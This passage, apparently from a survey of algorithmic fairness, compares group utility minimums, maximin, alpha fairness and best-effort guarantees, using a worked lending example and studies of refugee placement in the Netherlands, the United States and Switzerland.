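Baumann and colleagues' sufficientarian criterion requires Vₐ(d) ≥ t for every group a, where Vₐ(d) is the group's average utility under decision rule d and t is the minimum. If a claim differentiator applies, the average covers only the members with the relevant claim. A minimum recall is a special case of this criterion if an approval is worth 1 to a person who would repay and a refusal is worth 0, because the average utility of a group's would-be repayers then equals the group's recall. A regulator who requires a recall of at least 70 per cent is requiring an average utility of at least 0.7 for each group's would-be repayers and setting no minimum for anyone else.

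A rule d* satisfies maximin, which makes the worst-off group as well off as possible, if

minₐ Vₐ(d*) ≥ minₐ Vₐ(d) for every available rule d.

Hertweck and colleagues point out that an auditor can check a minimum from the results of the rule in use. To check maximin, the auditor must also know what other rules would have achieved. For example, lending records could show that B's utility is 0.20, but the auditor would need the refused applicants' risk scores to discover that it could have been 0.29.

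If a regulator raises the minimum utility guaranteed to every group until no rule can satisfy a higher one, the result is maximin, which makes the worst-off group as well off as possible.

Neither criterion determines how well the better-off group should do. In the loan example, any rule that gives B 0.29 and A at least 0.29 satisfies maximin, including the rule that refuses 259 of A's best applicants. Those applicants are safe under a minimum or maximin because the lender makes money on them and gains nothing by turning them away. This protection depends on the decision maker's own interests, so it would be weaker where the decision maker benefited from refusing such applicants.

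### Welfare-based rules without group minimums

Other researchers also start from people's welfare but do not set a minimum for each group. In *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance*, Heidari, Ferrari and colleagues (2018) borrow a thought experiment from the philosopher John Rawls. A designer imagines being one of the people the model will assess, without knowing which one, and asks which model a cautious person would choose.

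Suppose one model gives five people a benefit of 0.8 each, and another gives them 0.78, 0.90, 0.92, 1.1 and 1.3. Someone who cared only about equality would choose the first. But the second is the better bet for someone behind the veil of ignorance, who doesn't know which of the five they will be, because they would have a four in five chance of gaining at least 0.1 and a one in five chance of losing 0.02.

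To turn this into a constraint, Heidari and colleagues raise each person's benefit b to a power α between 0 and 1, which gives more weight to gains for people who have little. The designer then minimises prediction error while keeping the average of b^α at or above τ. As with a minimum guarantee, the decision maker pursues a goal subject to a lower limit on welfare, but here the limit applies to an average over the whole population and ignores group membership.

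In the loan example, the lender could meet a minimum for average utility across all applicants without helping group B. Leaving out risk aversion, average utility across the 2,000 applicants is 0.34 under the lender's original rule. To meet a minimum of 0.36, the lender would have to make 100 more loans to people with a 0.6 chance of repaying. It could make all of them in A, which would raise A's utility to 0.55 and leave B's at 0.17. The lender could still do this if risk aversion were included, because applicants with the same prospects count the same in either group. Heidari and colleagues say that their approach extends readily to groups, but a designer would have to add that extension to protect B.

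In an experiment on the COMPAS data, raising the minimum required level of overall welfare narrowed the racial gaps in both false positive and false negative rates. The benefit was 0 for people who wrongly missed out on the favourable label, 1 for people with a correct label, and 1.5 for people who got the favourable label undeservedly. With these values, giving more people the favourable label always increases welfare. The gaps therefore shrink as the model moves towards giving everyone that label, and accuracy falls. This is weak evidence about lending, where an undeserved approval can leave the borrower in default.

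Chen, Hooker and Leben (2024), in *Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization*, go further and make welfare the goal itself. They use a standard formula called alpha fairness, in which a decision maker with a fixed number of places maximises

W = Σ uᵢ^(1 − α)/(1 − α),

where uᵢ is person i's utility. When α = 1, the sum of the logarithms of the utilities takes the place of this formula. (Here a larger α means more concern for the badly off, whereas in Heidari and colleagues' formula a smaller one does.) With α = 0 the decision maker maximises total utility, and as α grows without limit the rule approaches maximin.

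The best policy chooses the people whose selection adds most to W. Suppose one candidate starts with a utility of 1 and would gain 0.5, while another starts with 2 and would gain 0.8. With α = 0, the second candidate gets the place, but with α = 1 the first does, because the logarithm of utility rises by 0.41 for the first and 0.34 for the second.

Chen and colleagues used this formula to find the welfare-maximising selections when a disadvantaged group starts with lower utility, and compared them with the usual parity measures. In one case, members of this group also gained somewhat less from selection, and the decision maker selected 60 per cent of the population. The two groups' selection rates were equal when α was about 0.83. With α = 1, a common choice in applications, the disadvantaged group had the higher rate. Equal selection rates can therefore mean selecting fewer people from a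 disadvantaged group than under a widely accepted welfare standard.

The result reversed when selection could do harm, as with a mortgage that ends in eviction. Only two thirds of the disadvantaged group would have benefited from selection, and the formula never selected more than that share of the group, however large α was. Equal selection rates would have required harmful selections once the decision maker selected more than two thirds of the population.

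They also found that equal opportunity sometimes amounts to accuracy and adds no separate concern for the disadvantaged. This happens when there are exactly as many places as qualified people and the decision maker selects the qualified members of each group first. The only way to equalize qualified people's chances across groups while maximizing welfare is then to select all of them and nobody else.

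Alpha fairness gives a group priority only to the extent that its members start with less. Refused applicants in A and B have the same utility, so the formula would treat an applicant from A and an applicant from B alike if both had a 0.6 chance. A group minimum gives the lender a reason to choose the applicant from B, because B's average is low. This is a strength if a low group average is itself a reason to favour a particular member, and a weakness otherwise.

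### The loan example under each requirement

For each requirement, the lender in this table chooses the rule that satisfies it at the lowest cost.

| Requirement | Lender's earnings | Utility of A | Utility of B | False negative rate, A | False negative rate, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 560 | 0.51 | 0.17 | 25% | 64.7% |
| Minimum of 0.20 | 545 | 0.51 | 0.20 | 25% | 55.9% |
| Minimum of 0.29 | 500 | 0.51 | 0.29 | 25% | 29.4% |
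| Equal false negative rates | 475 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 29.4% | 29.4% |
| Both error rates equal | 428 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 29.4% | 29.4% |
| Equal utility | 319 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 57.4% | 29.4% |

To reach a minimum of 0.20, the lender lends to 75 more people in B, each with a 0.6 chance of repaying. Each loan adds 0.4 to the group's total utility and costs the lender 0.2. To reach a minimum of 0.29, the lender must lend to all 300 such applicants.

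Equalizing both error rates does more harm than equalizing false negative rates alone because the lender must make more bad loans in A to raise A's false positive rate to B's 28.6 per cent. One way to do this is to refuse about 47 of A's best applicants and lend to about 35 of its riskiest, who can expect to be worse off with a loan, while nobody in B benefits.

The minimum of 0.29 gives B as much as either form of error-rate parity does and leaves both A and the lender better off. More generally, *Fair Classification and Social Welfare* (2019) found that decisions that look fairer by parity measures are often worse for people's welfare than decisions that look less fair, and that the losers can include the groups that parity is supposed to help.

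Compared with equal false negative rates, a minimum of 0.20 saves the lender 70 and raises A's utility by 0.03, but it lowers B's by 0.09. A regulator who replaced parity with this guarantee would weaken protection for the worse-off group. Defenders of parity could fairly add that their rule brought B's utility to 0.29 without anyone having to choose a target, though parity does not always help the worse-off group. With a minimum, B's utility depends directly on the level the regulator picks.

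## How high should the minimum be, and who decides?

In the loan example, each 0.01 added to group B's utility costs the lender 5, up to the maximum of 0.29. A regulator can use this figure to calculate the cost of any minimum but still needs a reason to choose one.

### A level or a share

A regulator could also guarantee B a share of the total benefit. Under the lender's original rule, applicants gain 680 in total and B gets 170, or 25 per cent. If the lender also approves all 300 people in B with a 0.6 chance of repaying, B's total rises to 290 while A's stays at 510. B's share is then 36.25 per cent, the most it can reach through extra loans.

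Suppose the regulator requires 40 per cent. The lender can comply only by reducing A's total from 510 to 435, and the cheapest way is to refuse about 88 of A's best applicants. Those applicants lose 75 in expected benefit, the lender loses about 62 in profit, and B gains nothing from the refusals. A guaranteed share can therefore bring back levelling down, even though it is worded as a minimum. When two groups are the same size, guaranteeing a share of 50 per cent is the same as requiring equal utility.

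B's share can change even when nothing changes for B. It would fall, for example, if A's borrowers found a more profitable use for their loans. It also depends on where zero utility is set. Adding 1 to everyone's utility would raise B's share from 25 to 44 per cent without changing any decision. With a guaranteed level, adding 1 to the minimum as well means that the same rules pass as before. A share and a level are equivalent only when the total is fixed, as with a set number of identical grants.

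### Where a level can come from

An absolute standard is a number that someone defends on its merits, such as a recall of 80 per cent in cancer screening. Mittelstadt and colleagues use this kind of standard in their minimum rate constraints. When they gradually raised the required selection rate on an income dataset, women's rate rose alone until it matched men's, and then both rose together. Accuracy fell sharply as the required rate approached 100 per cent, because more than three quarters of the people in the data had the unfavourable outcome.

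They also tried raising women's rate to match men's original rate, which was higher than the level parity had produced. This removed the gap without lowering men's rate, but it reduced accuracy more than stopping at the parity level. Mittelstadt and colleagues say that the choice needs local discussion of how much harm is acceptable and that mathematical convenience cannot settle it. That seems right, but it doesn't specify how high the minimum should be.

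Other benchmarks get the number from a comparison:

| Benchmark in the loan example | Minimum for A | Minimum for B | Lender's earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute standard of 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 545 |
| Status quo (the lender's original rule) | 0.51 | 0.17 | 560 |
| Maximin | 0.29 | 0.29 | 500 |
| 90% of what the group's own best rule would give | 0.53 | 0.26 | 504 |

A status quo benchmark ensures that no group is worse off under a new system than under the old one. It is easy to explain and requires little sacrifice, but it also preserves whatever was wrong with the old system, so group A's minimum is 0.51 and group B's is only 0.17.

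When places are scarce, maximin can lead to equality. *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* (2026) gives conditions under which maximin coincides with equal opportunity if groups have equal base rates.

The last row compares each group with the best that any rule could do for it. Approving every applicant at 0.9 or 0.6 achieves this, and would give A 0.59 and B 0.29. To bring both groups to 90 per cent of those figures, the lender must make about 228 extra loans in B and 53 in A. A gets extra loans even though it is already the better-off group, because the benchmark includes what its applicants at 0.6 stand to gain from a loan.

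Another benchmark is how well each group could do with only its proportional share of the resources. It adds nothing in the loan example, where the lender has money for everyone, but it matters when good places are limited.

### Closeness to the best rule for the group

Some groups are harder to predict than others, and equal error rates can then hold back the easier group for no benefit. Krishnaswamy, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Fair for All*, propose a "best-effort" guarantee instead. For each group g, they find the available rule that makes the fewest mistakes on that group. The rule in use, h, must then satisfy

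errors of h on g ≤ δ × (fewest possible errors on g) + γ,

where δ is at least 1 and γ is a fixed allowance. With δ = 1.1 and γ = 5, a group whose best rule makes 30 mistakes may suffer at most 38. A harder group whose best rule makes 80 may suffer at most 93.

The idea can extend to groups that nobody has named. In one example, an employer sorts candidates into two jobs using two traits. The first trait predicts the right job perfectly for one gender and the second does so for the other, but the employer does not know anyone's gender. Using only the first trait is 100 per cent accurate for one gender and 50 per cent accurate for the other. Choosing between the traits at random is 75 per cent accurate for both.

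Krishnaswamy and colleagues prove that the strongest guarantee an employer can give every possible group at once is an accuracy equal to the group's share of the data, provided some available rule would classify that group perfectly. Such a group making up 30 per cent of the data would get at least 30 per cent accuracy. Their method achieves this by maximising the sum of the logarithms of each person's chance of a correct decision. The guarantee is weak, since tossing a coin would classify half of any group correctly on average, but the method did much better than its guarantee in experiments.

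A shorter list of groups allows stronger guarantees. The second method, BeFair, covers only groups that a linear formula can pick out from people's recorded features. It works like a game in which one player proposes a rule and the other looks for the group that could gain the most from a different rule. The first player then revises the rule to reduce that group's errors.

| Overall accuracy | Income data | COMPAS data |
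|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, no guarantee | 83% | 75% |
| BeFair, δ = 1.1 | 80% | 71% |
| BeFair, δ = 1 | 79% | 70% |
| Guarantee for every possible group | 78% | 64% |

With δ = 1, BeFair cut the largest shortfall of any covered group by about half on the COMPAS data and by a third on the income data. With δ = 1.1, the largest remaining shortfall was around 1 per cent of the whole dataset. For a group that makes up 5 per cent of the data, that could mean mistakes on about a fifth of its members.

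Krishnaswamy and colleagues count every mistake equally, but they acknowledge that false positives and false negatives matter differently in decisions about loans or bail. Replacing accuracy with utility, as in the loan table, allows the two kinds of mistake to be weighted differently. The benchmark is also low for any group with poor data, which is harder to fix. If a lender has poor records on B, even the best rule for B will make many mistakes, so the lender can meet the guarantee without improving the records.

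### Placing refugees

The fullest study of competing benchmarks concerns the assignment of refugees to regions. Many governments choose the region where a refugee will live, and that choice strongly affects whether the refugee finds work. Statistical models can now predict each person's chance of finding a job in each region, and an algorithm can use these predictions to raise total employment. *Group fairness in dynamic refugee assignment* (Freund, Lykouris and colleagues, 2023) examines how this affects particular groups and how an agency could guarantee each group a minimum.

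In one example, an agency must place two groups of 50 people in two locations with 50 places each. Members of group A have a 0.9 chance of finding work in Location 1 and 0.7 in Location 2. For group B, the chances are 0.2 and 0.1. Both groups do better in Location 1, but A gains more from it, so the agency maximises employment by sending all of A there and all of B to Location 2.

Freund and colleagues then consider three fairness rules, each of which turns into a minimum employment rate for every group:

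- The random rule guarantees what a group could expect if the agency assigned people by lottery. Many countries' existing procedures come close to this.
- The proportionally optimised rule gives each group a part of every location's places in proportion to its size. The minimum is the best employment rate that the group could achieve by distributing its own members over those places.
- The maximin rule sets one minimum for all groups, as high as every group can reach at the same time.

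In the example, the random rule requires 0.80 for A and 0.15 for B. The proportional rule requires the same, because members of a group are identical and it makes no difference which of them go where. Maximin requires 0.20 for everyone. The table adds a best-effort benchmark, which gives each group the same fraction of the best utility it could have and makes that fraction as large as possible.

| Requirement | Members of A in Location 1 | Expected jobs, A | Expected jobs, B | Total |
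|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Random or proportional | 25 | 40 | 7.5 | 47.5 |
| About 85% of each group's best | 15 | 38.1 | 8.5 | 46.5 |
| Maximin | 0 | 35 | 10 | 45 |

The agency cannot make the two groups' employment rates equal, because A's rate never falls below 0.7 and B's never exceeds 0.2, whatever the agency does with the 100 people. It can still aim for a minimum.

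Every member of B who moves to Location 1 displaces a member of A. The member of B gains 0.1 expected jobs and the member of A loses 0.2, so under maximin B gains five expected jobs in total and A loses ten. Unlike the 88 refusals in the loan example, A's loss makes B's gain possible, so this is not levelling down. Someone who counts every job equally would still object to the net loss. Someone who cares most about the worst off would point out that B's employment rate has doubled.

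### How the placement algorithm meets the minimums

A real agency must place each case before it knows who will arrive next. If it sends everyone to their best location, the good locations soon fill up. A standard method from airline pricing gives each location an opportunity cost, μ, which estimates how much a place there would be worth to someone who arrives later. The agency then picks the location where the predicted chance of a job, w, exceeds μ by the most.

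Freund and colleagues add an amplifier, λ, for each group. To derive it, they begin with total employment, add μ for every unused place in a location, and add λ times the amount by which each group exceeds its minimum. In this sum, placing a member of group g in location j contributes w to employment and λ × w to the group's surplus, and uses up a place worth μ. The best location for that person is the one with the highest value of

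(1 + λ_g) × w_j − μ_j.

If a group would reach its minimum anyway, its λ is zero and nothing changes for its members. A group that would otherwise fall short gets a positive λ, so differences between locations count for more when the agency places its members.

In the two-group example, members of A prefer Location 1 by 0.2 and members of B by only 0.1, so A gets every place there. Suppose B must reach 0.15. An amplifier of 1 doubles B's scores, so Location 1 is worth an extra 0.2 to either group. If the opportunity cost is 0.2 higher in Location 1 than in Location 2, the locations tie for everyone and the agency can split the places evenly. The amplifier also measures how much the total falls when B gains: one more job for B means two fewer for A, so the total falls by one. Real scores vary from person to person, so ties are rare, and the agency can use the amplifier to help pick out the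 members of B who would gain most.

This method works well for large groups. The bound on a group's shortfall includes a term inversely proportional to the square root of the group's expected size, so the term is ten times as large for a group of 4 as for a group of 400. The method fails for small groups because an average over a handful of people varies widely by chance, and because one late arrival who finds the good locations full can pull the whole group below its minimum.

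Freund and colleagues fix this with a second algorithm. Whenever someone arrives, it checks whether the group could be expected to reach its minimum if this person took the usual recommendation and every later member got their best location. If not, the person goes to their best location. The algorithm also reserves a few places in each location for such cases, so that late arrivals can benefit too. In the experiments, one reserved place per location was enough.

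### What the minimums cost in the United States and the Netherlands

Freund and colleagues tested both algorithms on 2016 records from the United States and the Netherlands. The American data covered 1,175 cases that a resettlement agency had placed in 27 locations. The researchers grouped these by country of origin, which gave 26 groups of 1 to 331 cases. The Dutch data covered 1,543 cases and 35 locations. These cases were grouped either by age, into ten groups, or by education, into seven, and every group had at least 30 cases. Employment meant a job within 90 days in the United States and within two years in the Netherlands. The researchers drew 50 simulated sequences of arrivals from each dataset.

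The next table shows predicted employment under maximin minimums as a percentage of the highest total an agency could reach with perfect foresight and no minimums.

| Method | Dutch age groups | Dutch education groups | American groups by origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random placement | 46% | 46% | 67% |
| Opportunity costs only, no minimums | 98% | 98% | 99% |
| With group amplifiers | 96% | 98% | 98% |
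| With amplifiers and protection for small groups | 95% | 97% | 97% |

Adding minimums lowered total employment by at most three percentage points of the possible total. The reduction stayed within that limit when the researchers replayed the 2016 arrivals in their true order, using only 2015 data to set the amplifiers and opportunity costs. In that test, total employment in the American data fell from 92 per cent of the optimum to 89 per cent when the strongest protection was added.

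The loss in total employment is much smaller here than in the two-group example, where maximin eliminated a tenth of all jobs. Freund and colleagues suggest this is because many people's scores are nearly the same. Suppose one person has chances of 0.70 and 0.40 in two locations, and another has 0.68 and 0.39. Moving the second person to the better location and the first to the worse one lowers total expected employment by only 0.01, but raises the second person's chance from 0.39 to 0.68. An algorithm that maximizes only the total will keep placing people from the second person's group in the worse location to gain that 0.01.

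Without minimums, the worst-off group in several of the tests had, on average, less than half of its required employment rate. With amplifiers, the worst-off group in the Dutch tests averaged at least 91 per cent of its required rate. The American data included many tiny groups and so required the second algorithm, with which the average was at least 92 per cent. These averages fall slightly short of the required rates, so "guarantee" overstates the result.

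| Method | Smallest group: how often it fell short | Third-largest group: how often it fell short | Third-largest group: average share of its minimum when short |
|---|---|---|---|
| No minimums | 100% | 100% | 82% |
| Group amplifiers | 91% | 56% | 98% |
| Amplifiers and small-group protection | 0% | 82% | 98% |

The second algorithm helped the smallest group but made the large group miss its target more often, though the shortfall was only about 2 per cent. A regulator who recorded only passes and failures would think the large group had suffered badly.

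Which groups received protection also depended on the benchmark. In the Netherlands, younger people find work more easily, so the random and proportional rules set progressively lower minimums for older groups. Maximin set the same minimum for all, which made it the least demanding of the three rules for the five youngest groups and the most demanding for the two oldest. The algorithm without minimums met the random benchmark for nearly every group but fell far below the maximin benchmark for the oldest groups. An agency could therefore judge the same placements acceptable or unacceptable, depending on which benchmark it chose.

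### Predicted jobs and actual jobs

All of these results use predicted employment, and Freund and colleagues assume that the predictions are right. An algorithm that picks the location with the highest prediction tends to pick places where the prediction is too high by chance. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) uses refugee placement to question gains estimated in this way. For the same reason, a group's predicted employment may also meet the required minimum when its actual employment falls below it.

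*AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that gives some idea of the difference. The Swiss migration authority used a placement tool called GeoMatch between 2020 and 2023. About 2,000 cases were randomly assigned so that officials saw either the algorithm's recommendation or a random canton, and neither the officials nor the refugees knew which. Refugees in the random arm had work in 22.3 per cent of the months in their first three years. The algorithm raised this by 2.2 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.05 to 4.33. For people placed in 2022 and 2023, after the pandemic, the gain was 3.9 points.

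In relative terms, the gains were about 10 and 17 per cent, whereas in the Dutch simulations the best placement more than doubled employment compared with random placement. The comparison is rough because the Swiss tool had no data on education or work experience and operated under strict quotas, but it is a reason to treat the simulated gains and losses from minimums as approximate.

The trial also shows how an agency could check a status quo minimum against real outcomes. The random arm approximates what Swiss refugees would have experienced without the algorithm, so comparing the two arms within each group would show whether the algorithm left that group worse off. With 2,000 cases, the estimates for small groups would be very uncertain. Bansak and colleagues found that the whole distribution of employment moved upward, and argue that a refugee who knew nothing of their own circumstances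 would have reason to prefer the algorithm. But one nationality could still be worse off if the others gained enough.

Swiss quotas offer some protection against that. Each canton takes refugees roughly in proportion to its population, and several nationalities must be spread over the cantons in the same proportions, so each of these nationalities gets a proportional share of the places, much as in the proportionally optimised rule. Freund and colleagues use that division only to calculate a minimum. People from different groups can still exchange places as long as every group gets its minimum, whereas a fixed quota prohibits those exchanges. Bansak and colleagues say that the quotas limited the gains, especially from placing people near others of the same origin or where they speak the local language.

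### Who chose the groups and the levels

Freund and colleagues leave the choice of groups and fairness rule to the agency using the algorithm, and the software then calculates the minimums. For their tests, they chose groups partly for illustration and partly because those groups mattered to the agencies they worked with. An official at the Dutch reception agency told them that fairness was "an absolute necessity" and that the challenge was to turn it into choices a programmer could use.

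Picking a rule by name is easier than picking a number, but it can hide what the decision involves. An official who selects "maximin" for the Dutch age groups is choosing to favour people in the two oldest groups, perhaps without having seen the figures. The choice of groups matters as much. The method puts each person in exactly one group, so protecting age groups does not automatically protect people with little education, and someone who is both old and poorly educated gets no extra protection.

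In Switzerland, the migration authority chose what the algorithm should maximise, which facts about a refugee it could use, and how to combine predictions for members of a family. The authority consulted the cantons when designing the trial. Refugees' own preferences counted only in narrow cases such as close family ties or health needs. Placement officers could overrule any recommendation but followed 97 per cent of them. When officers overrule so few recommendations, the people who set the algorithm's target and constraints decide most placements.

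Would the public set the level differently? *Learning to Be Fair* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2021) studied free rides to court for people who might otherwise miss a hearing and risk arrest. In Santa Clara County, California, Vietnamese clients tend to live farther from the courthouse, so their rides cost more. With a budget of $80,000, the policy that maximized court appearances would spend an average of $7.40 per white client and $5.38 per Vietnamese client.

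They asked 136 Americans about a similar, imaginary county with equal numbers of Black and white residents, in which Black residents lived farther away. Respondents saw how many people would avoid jail under different divisions of the rides. The vast majority accepted fewer people avoiding jail overall to give Black clients more rides. Democrats and Republicans both gave Black clients about half the rides on average, but opinions varied widely within each party.

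The poll was about shares of rides, so we can learn little from its results about where people would set a minimum. Its method is more useful. Respondents chose between outcomes the county could actually achieve and saw the tradeoffs of each, so they did not have to name an abstract weight for fairness. A regulator could present the loan example the same way, showing the lender's earnings beside each possible minimum for B. Applicants from both groups could take part in the choice, as could the lender's customers, who might pay for it through higher interest rates. The range of answers in the poll suggests that they would disagree, so someone would still need the authority to decide.

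### When a minimum cannot be met

Freund and colleagues accept a set of minimums only if an agency with perfect foresight could have met all of them together. All three of their rules pass this test by construction if fractions of a person count, as in a lottery. But real agencies lack perfect foresight, and the researchers prove that for some rules, no algorithm that places people as they arrive can reliably come close to the minimums. With maximin, no such algorithm can always come close to both the minimums and the highest total that they allow.

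Maximin has another weakness, which appears in one of their proofs. Suppose a single refugee arrives from a group C whose members have no chance of work in any location. The highest rate that every group can reach is now zero, so the common minimum falls to zero and group B loses its protection. An agency can avoid this by fixing C's rate at its highest possible value and then applying maximin to the remaining groups. The random and proportional rules do not have this problem because B's minimum is calculated from B's own prospects.

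Minimums can also be achievable separately but not together. In the two-group example, giving A 90 per cent of its best possible rate requires placing at least 28 of its members in Location 1, but giving B 90 per cent of its best allows at most 10 members of A to go there. Someone has to decide in advance whether one group's minimum takes priority or both fall in the same proportion, to about 85 per cent, because otherwise the software's default settings will determine the outcome.

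Lowering a minimum until it is achievable gives the agency a rule it can follow, but it also removes the evidence of a problem. In the example, B satisfies maximin with four out of five members unemployed. An absolute standard of 0.30 could not be met, which would show that no choice of location is good enough. Krishnaswamy and colleagues keep this information by searching for the smallest allowance, γ, that makes their guarantee achievable. An agency could do the same with an absolute standard by placing people as well as it can and publishing the remaining shortfall.

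Mittelstadt and colleagues likewise argue that a hospital whose screening system cannot reach an acceptable recall can collect better data or pay for more frequent scans. Fairness software that only adjusts thresholds leaves these options out. For B, a required employment rate of 0.30 means 15 jobs, five more than any placement can provide. Bansak and colleagues cite an Italian programme of job mentoring and subsidised internships that raised refugees' employment by 10 percentage points, at a cost of about 3,000 Swiss francs per person. If it worked equally well for the 50 members of B, the agency could add the five missing jobs for about 150,000 francs.

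## How is a minimum guarantee built into a decision rule?

The lender in the loan example can reach a minimum for group B at the lowest cost by giving B's utility a weight and counting it alongside profit. This lowers B's threshold just enough to reach the minimum and leaves A's threshold unchanged. Making extra loans to random applicants could also reach the minimum, but would cost more. Methods that set minimums while training a model, or while collecting its data, use the same kind of weight.

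### A price on the group's utility

On average, a loan to an applicant with repayment chance p is worth 3p − 2 to the lender and 1.5p − 0.5 to the borrower. Suppose the lender treats each unit of utility for a group as worth λ units of profit. It should then approve an applicant from that group when

(3p − 2) + λ(1.5p − 0.5) ≥ 0.

Solving for p gives the group's threshold:

p ≥ (4 + λ)/(6 + 3λ).

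When λ is 0, the threshold is two thirds, as in the lender's original rule. As λ rises, the threshold falls towards one third, the point where borrowers break even, but never reaches it. The lender therefore never makes a loan that would leave the borrower worse off on average, however highly it values B's utility.

If the minimum is 0.20 for each group, group A already meets it, so its λ is 0 and its threshold stays at two thirds. Group B's extra loans go to people with a 0.6 chance of repaying. Each of these loans costs the lender 0.2 and gives the borrower 0.4. The lender's loss equals λ times the borrower's gain when λ is 0.5, which puts B's threshold at 0.6.

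At that price, the lender is indifferent between approving and rejecting each of the 300 applicants at 0.6, and it needs to approve only 75 of them to reach the minimum. It can choose those 75 by lottery, giving each applicant a one in four chance of a loan. In real data, few applicants have exactly the same score, so a lender could usually set the threshold between two applicants and avoid the lottery.

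No other rule that meets the minimum earns more profit than the lottery. With λ at 0.5, an applicant in B counts for 1.125 if their repayment chance is 0.9, zero if it is 0.6 and −1.125 if it is 0.3. No selection from B can therefore be worth more than 200 × 1.125 = 225 on this scale. A rule that meets the minimum gives B's 1,000 applicants a total utility of at least 200, which counts for at least 100 and leaves at most 125 for profit. The lottery earns exactly 125 from B and 420 from A, for a total of 545.

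Economists call λ a shadow price because it measures how much the decision maker gives up for one more unit of required utility. Here, raising B's minimum by one unit reduces the lender's profit by half a unit. A lender with real data can find λ by starting at zero and raising it until the group would have reached its minimum among past applicants. The group amplifiers in the refugee placement algorithm are also shadow prices.

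### Prices below zero

Raising a minimum can never increase the lender's earnings, because every rule that satisfies the higher minimum was already available under the lower one. The shadow price of a minimum is therefore always zero or positive.

Requiring equal utility can make a group's λ negative. If A's average utility has to match B's, it must fall from 0.51 to 0.29. The lender gives up 0.70 in profit for every 0.85 of utility it takes from A, so A's λ is −0.70/0.85, or about −0.82. The groups are the same size, so B's λ is 0.82.

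| Requirement | λ for A | Threshold for A | λ for B | Threshold for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Minimum of 0.20 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.60, with a lottery for 75 loans |
| Equal utility | −0.82 | 0.90, with a lottery for 341 loans | 0.82 | 0.57 |

A negative λ expresses levelling down mathematically, because it makes an applicant's gain count against approving them. A minimum cannot have this effect. If the lender and the borrower both expect to gain, both terms in the formula are positive or zero, so the lender approves the loan as long as it has enough money for everyone. Not every negative λ does damage, though, since any value between −0.82 and 0 would leave A's 600 best applicants with their loans.

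Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, found the same contrast in a model of a lender that balances its own losses against fairness. Giving fairness more weight never lowered any group's approval rate when fairness meant improving the position of the worst-off group, but it could lower the advantaged group's approval rate when fairness meant narrowing the gap between groups.

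Their model treats refusal as the only harm. Where loans themselves can hurt people, a minimum may reduce lending and leave borrowers better off. For example, a payday lender might gain 1 on a repaid loan and, because of its fees, lose only 0.25 on a default. It would lend to anyone with a repayment chance above 0.2, although borrowers break even at one third. A minimum for these borrowers would raise the lender's threshold.

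Valdrighi and colleagues focused on what happens when loans change people's credit scores and the same rule later assesses them again. A lender that gave fairness little weight could then do worse than one that gave it more, without its applicants being any better off. For the worst-off version of fairness, this holds if a loan to a disadvantaged applicant at the lender's break-even point leaves that person less costly to the lender later than a refusal would. For the gap version, it holds if that condition is met and the lender's gains on the disadvantaged group outweigh its extra losses on the advantaged one.

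### A threshold for each group

The threshold form is much more general than the loan example. Wilms and Heitz consider any yes-or-no decision that depends on an uncertain outcome, and any single fairness score calculated from the groups' average utilities, which can express a minimum, maximin or equality. A rule is Pareto-optimal if no other rule improves the decision maker's utility or the fairness score without worsening the other. They prove that every Pareto-optimal rule applies a threshold to people's chances of success, and that the threshold can differ between groups.

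The proof swaps approvals within a group. Suppose a lender approved 17 people in B with a 0.6 chance of repaying while refusing 8 people with a 0.9 chance. The 17 loans give borrowers a total utility of 17 × 0.4 = 6.8. Approving the 8 people instead would give borrowers the same total, 8 × 0.85 = 6.8, but the lender would go from losing 3.4 to earning 5.6. B's utility and the fairness score stay the same while the lender gains, so the original rule cannot have been Pareto-optimal. Such swaps remain possible until the lender applies a threshold to the group. They never affect the other groups, so the argument works for one group at a time.

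Earlier theorems, including one by Hardt and colleagues, covered particular parity constraints and assumed that designers would enforce them completely. The newer theorem also covers partial fairness and utilities that differ between groups. It does not cover equalized odds, which needs two fairness scores at once, or utilities that vary within a group.

Both designers and auditors can use the theorem. An auditor can find the best possible trade-off knowing only how many people in each group have each chance of success, without needing a good prediction for every individual. The auditor can then measure how far an existing system falls short of that trade-off.

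A system may apply different thresholds to different groups even when it does not know who belongs to which group. Wilms and Heitz ran an existing training algorithm, which had no access to group membership, on the Adult dataset, the same income data that Mittelstadt and colleagues used. A version that narrowed the gap in selection rates to five percentage points had lowered one group's threshold and raised the other's, although the thresholds were not sharp. This is possible because other personal details can reveal enough about group membership. The researchers acknowledge that this was a single case, but it suggests that removing group membership from the data may not be enough to prevent group thresholds.

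### When the best rule prefers lower chances

The theorem allows a reversed threshold, where a decision maker approves only people *below* a certain chance of success. Wilms and Heitz show that this can happen when people would gain from the decision at some chances of success and lose at others.

In one example, which could describe a drug with severe side effects, a patient gains 1 from treatment if they have the disease and loses 1 if they don't, so treatment is worthwhile for patients whose chance of having the disease is above 50 per cent. The decision maker gains 1 for treating a sick patient and loses 0.5 for treating a healthy one, so it prefers to treat anyone whose chance is above one third. The fairness score is the gap in average utility between two groups of equal size. If that gap must be smaller than 0.18, the decision maker's best rule for one group is to treat the patients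 *least* likely to be ill.

Shadow prices explain this result. A patient with chance p counts for

(1.5p − 0.5) + λ(2p − 1).

The better-off group's average must fall, so its λ is negative. When λ is between −0.5 and −1, the decision maker treats everyone in that group, including patients the drug will probably harm. When λ falls below −1, the decision maker starts to refuse treatment to the patients most likely to be ill. Harming some patients and neglecting others closes the gap with the smallest loss to the decision maker.

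Researchers call this kind of selection cherry-picking. *Cherry on the Cake* (2024) proves that it may be unavoidable under a wide range of fairness constraints when a designer looks for the optimal rule. A model can therefore have a low unfairness score and still treat people unfairly.

A minimum can lead to a reversed threshold only if approval would harm people who are almost certain to succeed. Otherwise both sides would gain from approving them, and the decision maker would approve them whenever λ is zero or above. A reversal could happen in a training scheme whose provider earns a fee for each participant who finds work. The provider prefers people who would have found a job anyway, but the course may only waste their time. A high enough minimum would make the provider prefer people with poorer prospects, who have more to gain.

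### Minimums for performance rates

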